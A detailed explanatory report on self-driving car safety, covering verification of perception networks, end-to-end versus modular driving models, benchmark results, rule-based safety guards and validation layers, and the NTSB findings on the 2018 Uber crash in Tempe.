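Suppose the model's range for the rate of correct perception reports in one region is 70% to 80%. If perception is correct in 75 of 100 new cases, there is about a 75% chance that the true rate is inside the range. If it is correct in only 60, the chance is under 2%. The final guarantee combines a confidence level with a success rate, for example 75% confidence that the system succeeds at least 99% of the time. The confidence falls when the new environment differs from the old one, which is better than a guarantee that stays the same regardless of conditions.

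The two tests were simple. In one, a simulated agent moved towards a waypoint on a 12-by-12 grid, with random errors in its estimate of the waypoint's position. The other used MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, and a network estimated the car's position from noisy images. Building the models on a laptop took about two minutes for the first test and five for the second.

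In the waypoint test, confidence was between 65% and 78% when conditions matched the original ones. It was zero in ten environments with added errors so large that the agent succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. The researchers excluded smaller errors because they could not establish whether those environments were outside the model. The test therefore leaves out gradual changes, such as a slightly dirty lens, which a car would encounter more often.

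The theorem combines the regions by taking the lowest confidence among them, but the experiments report the median because regions with little data gave very low values. Up to half of the regions could therefore have lower confidence than the reported figure, and for a car these might include the last ten metres before a pedestrian.

### Searching a simulator for crashes

Engineers can also look for failures directly. They choose a scenario with adjustable settings, such as the starting speed, the weather and the moment a pedestrian steps out, and run it in a simulator. Each run gets a score for how close it came to a crash, and an optimiser uses the scores to choose settings that are likely to bring the car closer to one. Because this only requires running the software, it works with a network of any size and with a complete production system.

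Search can find crashes, but it cannot prove that none remain. In the grayscale braking test, Akinwande and colleagues sampled 5,000 combinations of starting state and image variation in each cell, then ran a more targeted search, and found crashes in 3,464 cells. They proved that the other 6,536 cells had no crashes. The search had therefore found every failing cell, but confirming this required the proof, which took most of the 1,043 GPU-hours.

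For a single cell, 5,000 random runs without a crash show only that fewer than about 0.06% of such runs would crash, with 95% confidence. A rare combination of speed, distance and glare could still cause a crash every time.

Searching for failures also depends on a simulator, but errors in the simulator do less harm there than in a proof. A simulated crash that could not happen on a road wastes engineers' time, whereas a proof that relies on a simulator without glare may let a car onto the road with a fault the proof seemed to exclude. There is also some evidence that simulated failures carry over to the real world. Akinwande and colleagues cite a 2026 study of two-armed robots in which failures found in a world model matched real ones.

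### How far this is from a production car

The braking systems in these studies do not steer, and they face one stationary obstacle straight ahead, with no other road users, junctions or traffic lights. Each colour image contains 3,072 numbers, about 600 times fewer than the modest 1,000-by-600 image described at the start, and a production car has several cameras. The height of the sun is the only condition that the colour world model varies.

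Adding road users is harder than adding pixels. Two quantities divided into 100 steps each give 10,000 cells. One moving car would add two more quantities, its distance and speed, and bring the total to 100 million cells. At the grayscale test's rate of about a tenth of a GPU-hour per cell, checking them all would take ten million GPU-hours, or more than a thousand years on one GPU. Methods that divide only the difficult cells would reduce the figure, but Geng and colleagues used such a method in a braking test with four quantities, and more than half of the test was still undecided when the time ran out. The developer would also have to repeat much of the work after retraining the network.

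A more realistic goal may be to verify a small part of the car. In the Simplex design, only the monitor and the simple controller need a proof, so a small emergency-braking network could serve as the simple controller while a much larger model does the ordinary driving. Car makers already have access to enough computing power for the braking tests. The tests still need a stand-in for the camera that has been checked against real roads in the conditions where braking would matter most.

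## Why are developers moving to end-to-end driving models?

The networks that researchers can verify are small and do one job, such as braking for an obstacle. Many developers are moving instead to one large network trained to do most or all of the driving, mainly because they expect it to cope better with situations that nobody has written a rule for.

### From hand-written planners to one network

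End-to-end driving models are older than the current interest in them. In 2016, Nvidia engineers trained a network to steer from camera images alone, but *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* notes that such systems could handle only fairly simple motorway driving. For years afterwards, most products used neural networks for perception and hand-written code for planning.

UniAD, a research model from 2023, combines networks for detecting and tracking road users, mapping lanes, forecasting movement and planning a path, all trained together. Waymo's 2024 research model EMMA builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. It takes in camera images and text and writes out the car's future path as text. It can also list objects or describe the road.

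Tesla brought end-to-end driving to customers in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its Level 2 system. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a single network that turns camera images into vehicle controls replaced thousands of lines of rules. Version 14 is about 30 times larger and also uses sound to detect sirens. These descriptions originate with Tesla, which does not publish the design, so outsiders can't check how much hand-written code remains.

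Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, and Waabi, which began with self-driving lorries, also build end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* groups both with Tesla as companies whose networks turn sensor data directly into steering commands, though Waabi has described its system as interpretable. Nvidia offers Alpamayo, an open model with about ten billion parameters. In its work with Mercedes, Nvidia runs a conventional stack beside the end-to-end one.

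Chinese carmakers moved to end-to-end models at about the same time as Tesla. XPeng announced an end-to-end system in May 2024 that consisted of separate networks for perception, planning and general reasoning. Later that year, Li Auto released to customers an end-to-end model that runs alongside a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. As the companies describe them, these "end-to-end" systems have quite different designs.

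Mobileye also uses large networks but keeps them as separate components. Waymo told Axios in August 2026 that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard at its operating scale.

### The case for training everything together

Nobody can list every situation a car will meet. A sofa on a slip road and a police officer waving traffic through a red light each need a rule, and some rules will conflict as engineers add more. A network can instead learn a sensible response from how drivers handled similar situations, though it is hard to know in advance how similar they have to be.

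An object list also leaves out information. If a cyclist looks over her shoulder before pulling out, the list records her as a box with a position and a speed, and the planner gets no information about the glance. Detectors usually drop anything below a confidence threshold, so a half-hidden pedestrian whom the network rates as 40% likely may be missing from the list. In a jointly trained network, the planning layers can use the internal image features directly, so weak evidence can still make the car slow down.

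Errors also pass from one module to the next, and in a modular stack the planner's mistakes do nothing to improve the detector. Joint training works differently:

1. The network receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path.
2. The training software compares this path with the one the human driver took.
3. It calculates how much each parameter contributed to the difference, including those in the layers that process the images, and adjusts them all slightly.

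A detector trained on its own is penalised only slightly for placing a car half a metre too far away. Training it together with the planner penalises that mistake when it brings the planned path too close to the car. But careful drivers seldom come near a crash, so recordings of their driving contain few of the situations where such mistakes matter most.

Finally, supporters expect end-to-end models to improve with more data. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes a network that first learns to imitate human drivers, then trains on rare situations, many of them simulated, with rewards for keeping its distance and driving smoothly. Customers' cars supply new examples every day, whereas a hand-written planner improves only when an engineer changes it. The claim that more data will keep making the cars safer rests largely on reports from companies such as Tesla and Rivian about their own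 fleets.

### Which outputs can an engineer read?

Some end-to-end models, such as UniAD, still output objects, lanes and forecasts as well as a path. Others do not, though some of these, such as Alpamayo, can describe their reasoning in words.

However, the planner may not use the readable output. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based planner called LTF, in which one part of the network detects objects and another produces the path. Both parts use the same image features, and the object detection mainly helps with training. The network could therefore list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them, or slow down for someone who is not on the list. A safety layer could compare the path with the list, but a badly degraded image could make both wrong.

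### Good scores on recordings, missed turns in simulation

End-to-end models score close to human drivers on NAVSIM, which judges short plans made from recorded scenes, but they do much worse in closed loop, when they have to drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives, and ran six released models through them. On NAVSIM's turns, the four models with a comparable score made successful plans in 86–95% of cases. In closed loop, the six models passed 36% of the turns on average, even under a more lenient rule.

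| Driver | NAVSIM score (out of 100) | Turns passed in AlpaSim | Turns passed in Odyssey | Turns passed in HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | None | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

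UniAD's NAVSIM score comes from a separately trained version. Models did best in the simulator their developers had trained or reported on. Nvidia's Alpamayo, for example, passed 66% of turns in Nvidia's own simulator, AlpaSim, and 28% in Odyssey. When a model failed, the car usually left the road, hit something beside the road or did not take the turn. Only about a tenth of failures were at-fault collisions with another vehicle.

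Small errors were enough to make the models fail turns. Gao and colleagues found that the same model often passed a turn from one starting position and failed it from a slightly different one, although the two approaches looked alike. They then rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, each when the car pointed to one particular side. Uncorrected, a 4-degree error moves a car about 70 centimetres sideways over ten metres. Correcting the heading of each plan fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while a correction of the same size in a random direction fixed three.

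This fits the earlier point about open-loop tests, since human recordings contain few examples of a car pointing the wrong way halfway round a bend. Gao and colleagues did not establish why the models correct too little, but they improved a lane-keeping network from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by retraining 5% of its parameters. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. They then had the network drive in simulation, labelled each state it reached with a path back to the lane, and trained it on these examples, which raised the rate to 76%. Leaving out these examples lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators. The result suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the amount.

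None of the six models is a production system, and the companies' versions may handle turns much better. But the results show that a high NAVSIM score is poor evidence that a model can drive.

### Emergencies and the way benchmarks score them

Gao and colleagues also cite tests, modelled on Euro NCAP crash ratings, in which the 2023 models UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs. In a September 2026 benchmark of 28 kinds of dangerous event, the best of 20 learned models succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. The rule-based planner probably received the true positions of other vehicles, as PDM-Closed does, so the gap does not show that it would do better in a real car.

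Training on dangerous scenes can reduce end-to-end models' collisions in simulation. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) creates scenes that target a particular planner's weaknesses. In the NeuroNCAP simulator, training on these scenes cut the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for the SparseDrive model and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. *CriticalScenes* reduced SparseDrive's rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but UniAD improved only modestly. The two papers' results are not directly comparable because they report very different starting rates for SparseDrive in the same simulator.

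Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, left the original models unchanged and added one network to adjust the proposed path and another to estimate how well each version would turn out over the next few seconds. On 70 unfamiliar scenes in HUGSIM, UniAD's overall score rose from 22.2 to 60.9 out of 100, and the share of the route it completed rose from 39% to 94%.

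Scores like these are an incomplete measure of driving. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Bench2Drive multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each mistake. A model that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian still scores 50 out of 100. One model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 or 73.86 depending on how the test treats slow driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The test software can also replace a model's steering with its own, so the result may not reflect the model's driving.

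The models also handle unusual hazards poorly. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) edited recorded scenes to add hazards and checked whether the plans of seven models kept clear of them. ST-P3, a model from 2022, did best with 21%. DrivoR, which had the highest NAVSIM score of the six models in the table above, came last with under 5%. The test covered single plans rather than continuous driving, but a plan that ignores a hazard is a bad sign in either case.

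### What Tesla's road figures can support

Tesla is the largest source of road data, but its comparisons are company statements. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles between major collisions away from motorways when FSD is engaged, against about 0.7 million for US drivers generally. That is about seven times as far, but only 1.7 times as far as Teslas that people drive themselves with the usual safety features switched on.

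The smaller figure is fairer because the general figure includes many old cars without modern safety equipment. It still does not isolate the effect of the software, because drivers supervise FSD and can take over before a crash, and they may use it on easier roads or in better weather. Tesla would have to adjust for where and when people use FSD before the figure could support a claim about the network alone.

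### Fog, blur and failed cameras

An end-to-end model has no separate perception module, but it still has to extract the scene from its sensors. In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, Delcore (2026) tested UniAD and ST-P3 under 24 conditions covering weather, lighting, image distortion and sensor failure. When cameras failed, UniAD reported no objects, while ST-P3 reported objects that were not there. A distance rule applied to UniAD's output would therefore treat the road as empty, and one applied to ST-P3's would brake for nonexistent objects.

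Delcore measured the danger with a score that combines how soon an incident would happen, how close it would be and how severe the impact would be. He then trained a second program to predict the rise in this score from the models' intermediate outputs, so that a car could react while driving. When trained on severe conditions, the program also worked in milder ones, but when trained on mild conditions, it failed badly in severe ones. The outputs of the early stages, those closest to the camera, were the most informative. A model that goes straight from images to a path would not have these outputs. The thesis has not been peer-reviewed and covers only two research models, both now several years old.

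Wang and colleagues separated the effect of a scene's appearance from that of its road layout. They used an image generator to redraw 2,304 recorded scenes in ten styles, including heavy rain, snow, dusk and motion blur, while leaving the road and vehicles nearly unchanged. Three planners scored 5.8% to 10.1% lower on five styles held back for testing than on the original scenes, although the right path was the same.

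The researchers reduced the drop in score to 1% or less by replacing each planner's image-processing layers with DINOv3, a large network already trained on general images. They froze those layers so that training on driving could not change them. With a smaller version of DINOv3, the score fell by 2.2% when the layers stayed frozen and by 7.5% when they were trained along with the planner. The jointly trained version was slightly better on ordinary scenes, but adjusting every layer to the driving task made it more dependent on how its training images looked, which is a reason for caution about joint training.

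Weather raises collision rates in other models too. In *GraphWorld* (2026), a new planner's average collision rate on recorded scenes was 0.08% with clear images and 0.16–0.17% with simulated snow, rain or fog. SparseDrive's rate in the same simulated weather was 0.30–0.36%. The rates are low because the tests are open-loop and last only a few seconds.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let models adjust a small share of their parameters while driving. The adjustments are guided by comparing the car's predicted path with the one it actually took, and by favouring changes that make perception more confident. Under severe fog, noise and similar conditions, this reversed about 36% of the loss in path-prediction accuracy and 30% of the increase in collisions, but only 9% of the drop in NAVSIM score.

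The method may work less well when the model is driving the car on a road. The tests used recordings of human driving, so the car's position was independent evidence of what the model should have planned. A car that follows the model's plan will usually end up close to where the model predicted, even if the plan was wrong. Greater confidence doesn't show that the plan was right, since a model can become more certain of a mistake.

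### The case for separate components

With separate components, engineers can test and replace one part without retraining the rest, and when the car does something odd, they can find out whether it missed an object or planned badly. In the essay that warned against training one network on all the sensors, Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also point out that imitation teaches a network what drivers commonly do, even when it is wrong, such as rolling through stop signs. Engineers then have to filter the recordings or reward the right behaviour, which means they still write rules by hand, but for training instead of for the car to run.

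According to Gao and colleagues, DrivoR learned from rule-based scores of possible paths, and AutoVLA and an earlier Alpamayo model used such scores as rewards. Mobileye instead combines learned components with dedicated tools, much as a chatbot can use a calculator instead of learning long multiplication.

Mobileye also doubts that more data will be enough. Fixing a few causes brings a large improvement if they account for most failures, but if a thousand equally common causes remain, fixing one removes only 0.1% of the failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in 2016 that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training on meaningful parts of the task. For example, if the right manoeuvre depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible combinations, but separate components only have to learn the ten facts and a rule for combining them.

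The difference is probably smaller in practice, because networks can generalise to combinations that were not in their training data, and models such as UniAD are also trained on labels for objects and lanes. Mobileye sells components and Tesla sells an end-to-end system, so neither company is neutral. The turning tests support Mobileye's doubts about imitation, but Gao and colleagues did not run a complete modular stack, with its own detector, through the same turns, so we cannot tell from their results which design would have done better.

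## Can rules still constrain an end-to-end model?

An end-to-end driving model can still have a safety layer, but the layer's rules need distances and speeds from some source, and a pure end-to-end model may output only a path, such as the car's position every half second for the next four seconds.

Given only a planned path, software can check a few things, such as the car's speed and how sharply it would turn. Taking a bend with a 50-metre radius at 20 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, so the software can reject that path. With a map and the car's location, it can also check lanes and speed limits, but it can't tell whether the path runs into a stopped lorry. Marco Pavone, NVIDIA's lead researcher on self-driving cars, said when the company launched its Halos safety system in 2025 that end-to-end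 development rules out the traditional method of designing and verifying a system part by part.

### Where the rules can get their information

Developers have four main options, and often combine them.

| Option | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A second perception system feeds the safety layer | The second system detects what the driving model missed |
| The driving model also outputs objects, lanes and signals | These outputs are right even when the path is wrong |
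| Training penalises rule-breaking, or software picks the safest of several proposed paths | The road resembles the training scenes, or at least one proposed path is safe |
| A second learned model judges the path | It makes different mistakes from the driving model |

The first option still needs many of the resources of a modular stack, because the car has to run two sets of perception software. The second needs fewer, because many end-to-end models already produce object lists to help with training, and engineers can add such outputs to a model that lacks them.

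### A guard that uses the model's own outputs

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added a rule-based guard to TFv6, a successor to the TF++ model, without retraining it. At each time step, the guard works as follows:

1. TFv6 proposes a steering command and a throttle or brake command.
2. The guard collects the network's detected objects, its overhead map of the scene, its planned path, and the radar readings.
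3. Five rules turn this information into limits on the command.
4. If the proposal breaks a limit, the guard sends the nearest command that doesn't. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the current speed. All except the steering rule set upper limits on the same number, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), so they cannot conflict. If TFv6 proposes 0.4, the obstacle rule allows at most 0, and the red-light rule allows at most −0.3, the guard sends −0.3 and leaves the steering unchanged.

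The obstacle rule uses a shortened version of the RSS distance:

d_safe = v² / (2a) − v_f² / (2a_f) + v δ

Here v and a are the car's speed and braking rate, v_f and a_f are those of the vehicle ahead, and δ is the delay before the brakes act. The running example's values give 51.6 metres, ten metres less than RSS requires, because the formula leaves out the chance that the car speeds up before responding. The guard partly makes up for this by blocking the throttle whenever an obstacle is on the path and not clearly pulling away.

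The guard responds only to obstacles in a corridor around the planned path, so the car doesn't brake for vehicles parked at the kerb. The corridor narrows when the path clearly goes around the obstacle, so that the guard doesn't block a sensible manoeuvre. The guard therefore relies partly on the plan it is supposed to check.

The red-light rule calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line. With 20 metres left and braking of 4 metres per second squared, that is 12.6 metres per second, so a car doing 15 has to brake. But the guard weights this limit by the network's confidence that the light is red. If confidence is low, the guard restricts the speed only partially, whereas PURSS would treat a light that might be red as red. The weighting reduces needless stops, but the car may not stop for a real red light that the network detects with low confidence.

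### What the guard gained and lost

The main test was Fail2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes with rare hazards. Each hazard appears twice on the same road, once with objects like those in the training data and once with an unfamiliar appearance or arrangement.

| Driver | Familiar routes: driving score | Familiar routes: completed cleanly | Unfamiliar routes: driving score | Unfamiliar routes: completed cleanly |
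|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 90.2 | 93.3% | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| TFv6 with guard | 86.7 | 92.3% | 80.0 | 81.3% |

With the guard, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and ran out of time more often. On Bench2Drive, where TFv6 already did well, the share of routes completed cleanly fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so failures rose about fivefold.

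The gain on unfamiliar routes is probably real, though differences in test conditions may explain a little of it, because the unguarded scores come from a public leaderboard and the guarded ones from the team's own runs. A version of PDM-Lite that received the true state of the scene completed 95.3% of the same routes cleanly. Some of the remaining gap must come from perception, and some from the guard's limited role, since it can slow the car but cannot plan a new route around an obstacle.

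Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe one case where TFv6 accelerated towards a painted wall that it mistook for open road, and the guard stopped the car because radar detected something solid. In another, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. No permitted command would have let the car make progress, so the guard kept it stopped until time ran out. The researchers argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop very differently from a collision. That is fair for these tests, but a car that stops for no visible reason on a real road can also cause a crash.

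They call the corrections safe by construction, provided that perception reports the hazard correctly. RSS comes with a proof that its own rule keeps the car safe over a whole drive, but they give no such proof for the corrections.

### Rules in training and in the choice of path

In *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026), rules affect the model both during training and while it plans. The starting point is DiffusionDrive, a model that generates several possible paths and ranks them. Sural and Rajkumar added training penalties for leaving the road, moving jerkily and coming too close to others. For each nearby road user, the last penalty is

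max(0, d_col − d)

where d is the distance between the planned path and the road user at a given moment, and d_col is the smallest distance that carries no penalty. If d_col is 2 metres and the path passes 1.5 metres from a cyclist, the penalty is 0.5. Training averages these penalties with everything else the model is learning. This makes dangerous paths less common, but the model can still produce them.

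Software therefore chooses the final path while the car plans. It considers the model's top-ranked path, variations on it that differ by up to 5% in direction and speed or by less than a metre sideways, and the model's second- and third-ranked paths. It scores them all using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then picks the safest.

The test used NAVSIM, which gives a plan zero if it leads to a collision, leaves the road or heads in the wrong direction. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes and DriveSafer in 340, which is 48% fewer. Almost all of the improvement came from staying on the road. The number of plans that left the road fell from 448 to 154, while zero scores for other reasons fell from 205 to 186. The scores for avoiding collisions and keeping enough time to react barely changed.

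A likely reason is that the road's edge comes from a map, while the positions of other road users come from the model's own detections and forecasts. The map helps only if the car knows its location, and Sural and Rajkumar assume it knows this to within a fraction of a lane. They report only the combined effect of the penalties and the final choice, so how much each contributes is unclear.

The small variations also limit the options for the final choice. At 15 metres per second, a path that is 5% slower ends only 3 metres short of the original after four seconds. An emergency stop is therefore available only if the model itself proposes one, whereas SafetyNet always adds one to its alternatives. NAVSIM scores also predict closed-loop driving poorly, as the previous section showed.

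### Handing over to a different planner

The Simplex-like design by Janssen and colleagues, described earlier, hands over to a second planner when the network's path is too risky. Its monitor stores the scene as a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts such as "this vehicle is in that lane". Prioritized rules then determine how risky each part of the scene is. For example, a car normally has right of way at a junction, but a higher-priority rule removes that right when an ambulance approaches. The researchers set the switching threshold by experiment.

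The 89% fall in collisions reported earlier, from 48 to 5 in 160 simulated encounters, counts only collisions with the vehicle running the red light. In seven other runs, the second planner steered the car away from that vehicle and into a tree or a fence, because the planned path turned more sharply than the car could manage. Including those runs, there were 12 collisions, a fall of 75%.

TFv6 alone had eight collisions in the same encounters, so using a better driving model reduced collisions more than adding the monitor to an older one. Janssen and colleagues did not test the monitor with TFv6, where it might have helped further. The system also ran slower than real time, so it could not yet drive a real car.

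These results show the trade-off between the two kinds of intervention. A guard that mainly slows the car cannot steer it into a fence, but it also cannot steer it out of danger. A planner that takes over can steer the car into a fence or out of danger, so developers have to verify its paths as well as the monitor's decision to switch.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars use a large model whose parts train together, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, says these outputs allow safety checks while the car drives. It also describes a "separate and rigorous" onboard validation layer that verifies the paths the driving model generates.

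In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the layer in more detail, as a separate, "AI-based" safety system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The system uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

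The two posts are compatible, but they leave open how separate the layer is from the model. According to the 2025 post, the part of the model that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, separate software would be checking the path using the same view of the scene that the model used to generate it. The layer may also have its own perception, though neither post mentions this.

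Waymo has not said what the layer does after rejecting a path, how often it rejects one, or which of its limits are fixed code and which are learned. It has also published no test with the layer switched off. Its crash record covers the whole system, so it cannot show how much of the safety comes from the layer.

### Nvidia's parallel stack

NVIDIA's (2025) diagram of Halos shows an end-to-end model and a modular stack working side by side. Safety guardrails determine whether the car follows the end-to-end model's plan, once validated, or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's current driving software pairs an end-to-end stack, which runs Alpamayo, with what the company calls a safety-certified perception and planning stack.

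In a June 2026 post, NVIDIA described a set of rule-based safety functions that includes automatic emergency braking and its own perception of the surroundings. This design comes closest to the first option, a second perception system for the safety layer. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani claims that the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car to use the combined design, has redundant sensing, planning and execution.

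Company statements differ on how the car chooses between the two plans. Chief executive Jensen Huang said that an evaluator returns the car to the simpler stack when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, a vice president at the company, said that the car picks the safer and more comfortable path, which is usually the end-to-end model's.

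A trigger based on confidence would not fire if the model were confident but wrong, as with the overconfident detectors discussed earlier. Comparing the two paths could catch that mistake if the conventional stack had detected the object. But if the comparison also counts comfort, the system could choose a smoother path over a safer one unless it always ranks safety first.

The certificates also provide little information about perception. Kani lists outside assessments of cybersecurity, the operating system and complex electronics. These are useful, but none measures how often the networks miss a pedestrian. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that Halos pairs Alpamayo with independent safety checks, but it does not describe them. The company has not published how often the fallback takes over or how often both stacks miss the same object.

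Road evidence for a driverless version is also limited. In *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Potter reported in October 2026 that none of the European robotaxi, van and truck projects on Nvidia's platform was yet a full commercial service. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so a person supervises it. Nvidia offers Halos SAFE, tools for gathering safety evidence from simulation and road tests, but Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that it is neither a certificate nor a guarantee.

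### How independent is the checker?

A checker that uses the driving model's object list can catch bad plans but not missing objects. For example, if the object was on the list in 70% of the cases where a model planned a collision, the checker could prevent at most 70% of those collisions, however good its rules are. Preventing the rest would require another source of information about the objects.

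Developers could estimate what share of the remaining collisions the rules could never have prevented by checking whether the object in each simulated crash was on the list of detected objects. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues deliberately did not measure perception quality, so their results don't show this share.

The radar in their guard adds some independence, because it can detect an obstacle that no network recognises. The test does not show how the guard would handle manhole covers or overhead signs, which also reflect radar and may be on or above the planned path.

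A second network with its own list is more independent, but it may still share cameras, training recordings or labelling mistakes with the first. According to RoboHorizon, the Mercedes runs both stacks on a single chip and has no lidar. If low sun blinds the cameras, both stacks lose them, and the safety layer has to rely on any other sensors it uses. Such shared failures limit how much the second stack adds, as they do with redundant sensors.

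Shared development tools can also hide mistakes. Waymo builds its driving model, its simulator and the "Critic" that judges its driving from the same underlying model. Waymo warns that without a rigorous Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". A Critic that shares the driving model's blind spots could review a recording and miss the same unusual object the driving model missed. Waymo also uses human experts and several evaluation methods, which reduces this risk.

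### What false interventions cost

A checker that intervenes by mistake at a fixed rate becomes less useful as the driving model improves. Suppose a model plans something dangerous once in 1,000 miles, and the checker catches 90% of these plans but also brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 miles. Just over half of its interventions are mistaken. If a better model plans something dangerous only once in 100,000 miles, about 99% of the interventions are mistaken.

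Whether the checker still helps depends on how harmful its mistakes are. Suppose one needless braking in 200 causes a rear-end crash. Over 200,000 miles, the checker then causes one crash and stops 1.8 dangerous plans. If a third of those plans would have ended in a crash, it prevents 0.6 crashes, fewer than it causes. Rear-end crashes are often minor, though, so a checker that prevents collisions with pedestrians could still be worth having.

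The guard fit this pattern, helping on unfamiliar routes, where TFv6 often failed, and doing harm on Bench2Drive, where TFv6 rarely failed. A developer could make the guard less sensitive as the model improves, but it would then catch fewer of the rare failures that justify having it.

### Does a guarantee survive a learned checker?

Some hazards are difficult to write a rule for. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a road with clear lanes. A distance rule would let the car drive past, but a vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge from text, could recognise the danger and suggest another route.

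Janssen and colleagues avoided using such models as checkers because they can be slow and can invent things that aren't there. Waymo finds them too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, and uses them for slower reasoning alongside a faster system. If a model took one second to answer, a car at 15 metres per second would travel 15 metres in that time.

Developers also lose a guarantee when a learned checker replaces a fixed rule. A fixed rule rejects every path that violates it, provided perception is correct, but a network may accept a dangerous path even when perception is perfect.

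The guarantee can still hold if the learned checker can only add restrictions. For example, fixed code could enforce the RSS distance while a network makes the car drive more cautiously near a school. The car then keeps the safe distance even when the network is wrong, as long as the network cannot make it brake harder than a_maxbrake, the limit that protects the car behind. If the network can relax the fixed limit when it classifies a gap as safe, the proof no longer applies. Waymo describes both fixed constraints and learned techniques in its validation layer, but does not say which takes precedence.

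Without a proof, a developer can still test a learned checker on paths known to end in a crash. If the checker rejected all 300 paths in a test, the developer could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below about 1%, provided the paths were independent and typical of the driving model's mistakes. Retraining the driving model could change those mistakes, so the developer would need a new set of bad paths for each version.

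## What do crashes, recalls and road data show?

Researchers can compare the same car with and without a safety layer in simulation, but nobody has published such a comparison from public roads. The most detailed road evidence therefore comes from official investigations, in which experts can use a car's recorded data to trace a failure to one part of the software. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which for self-driving cars are usually software updates. These sources cover cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a rule prevented a crash.

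### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table lists the main steps from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

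| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
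| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The network never classified her as a pedestrian, but that mistake need not have been fatal. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her movement without them. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever it classified her as. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

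At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 20 metres per second. With a half-second response time and braking of 4 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 60 metres. But a safe-distance rule would not have triggered then, because the car's perception system had placed her outside its path.

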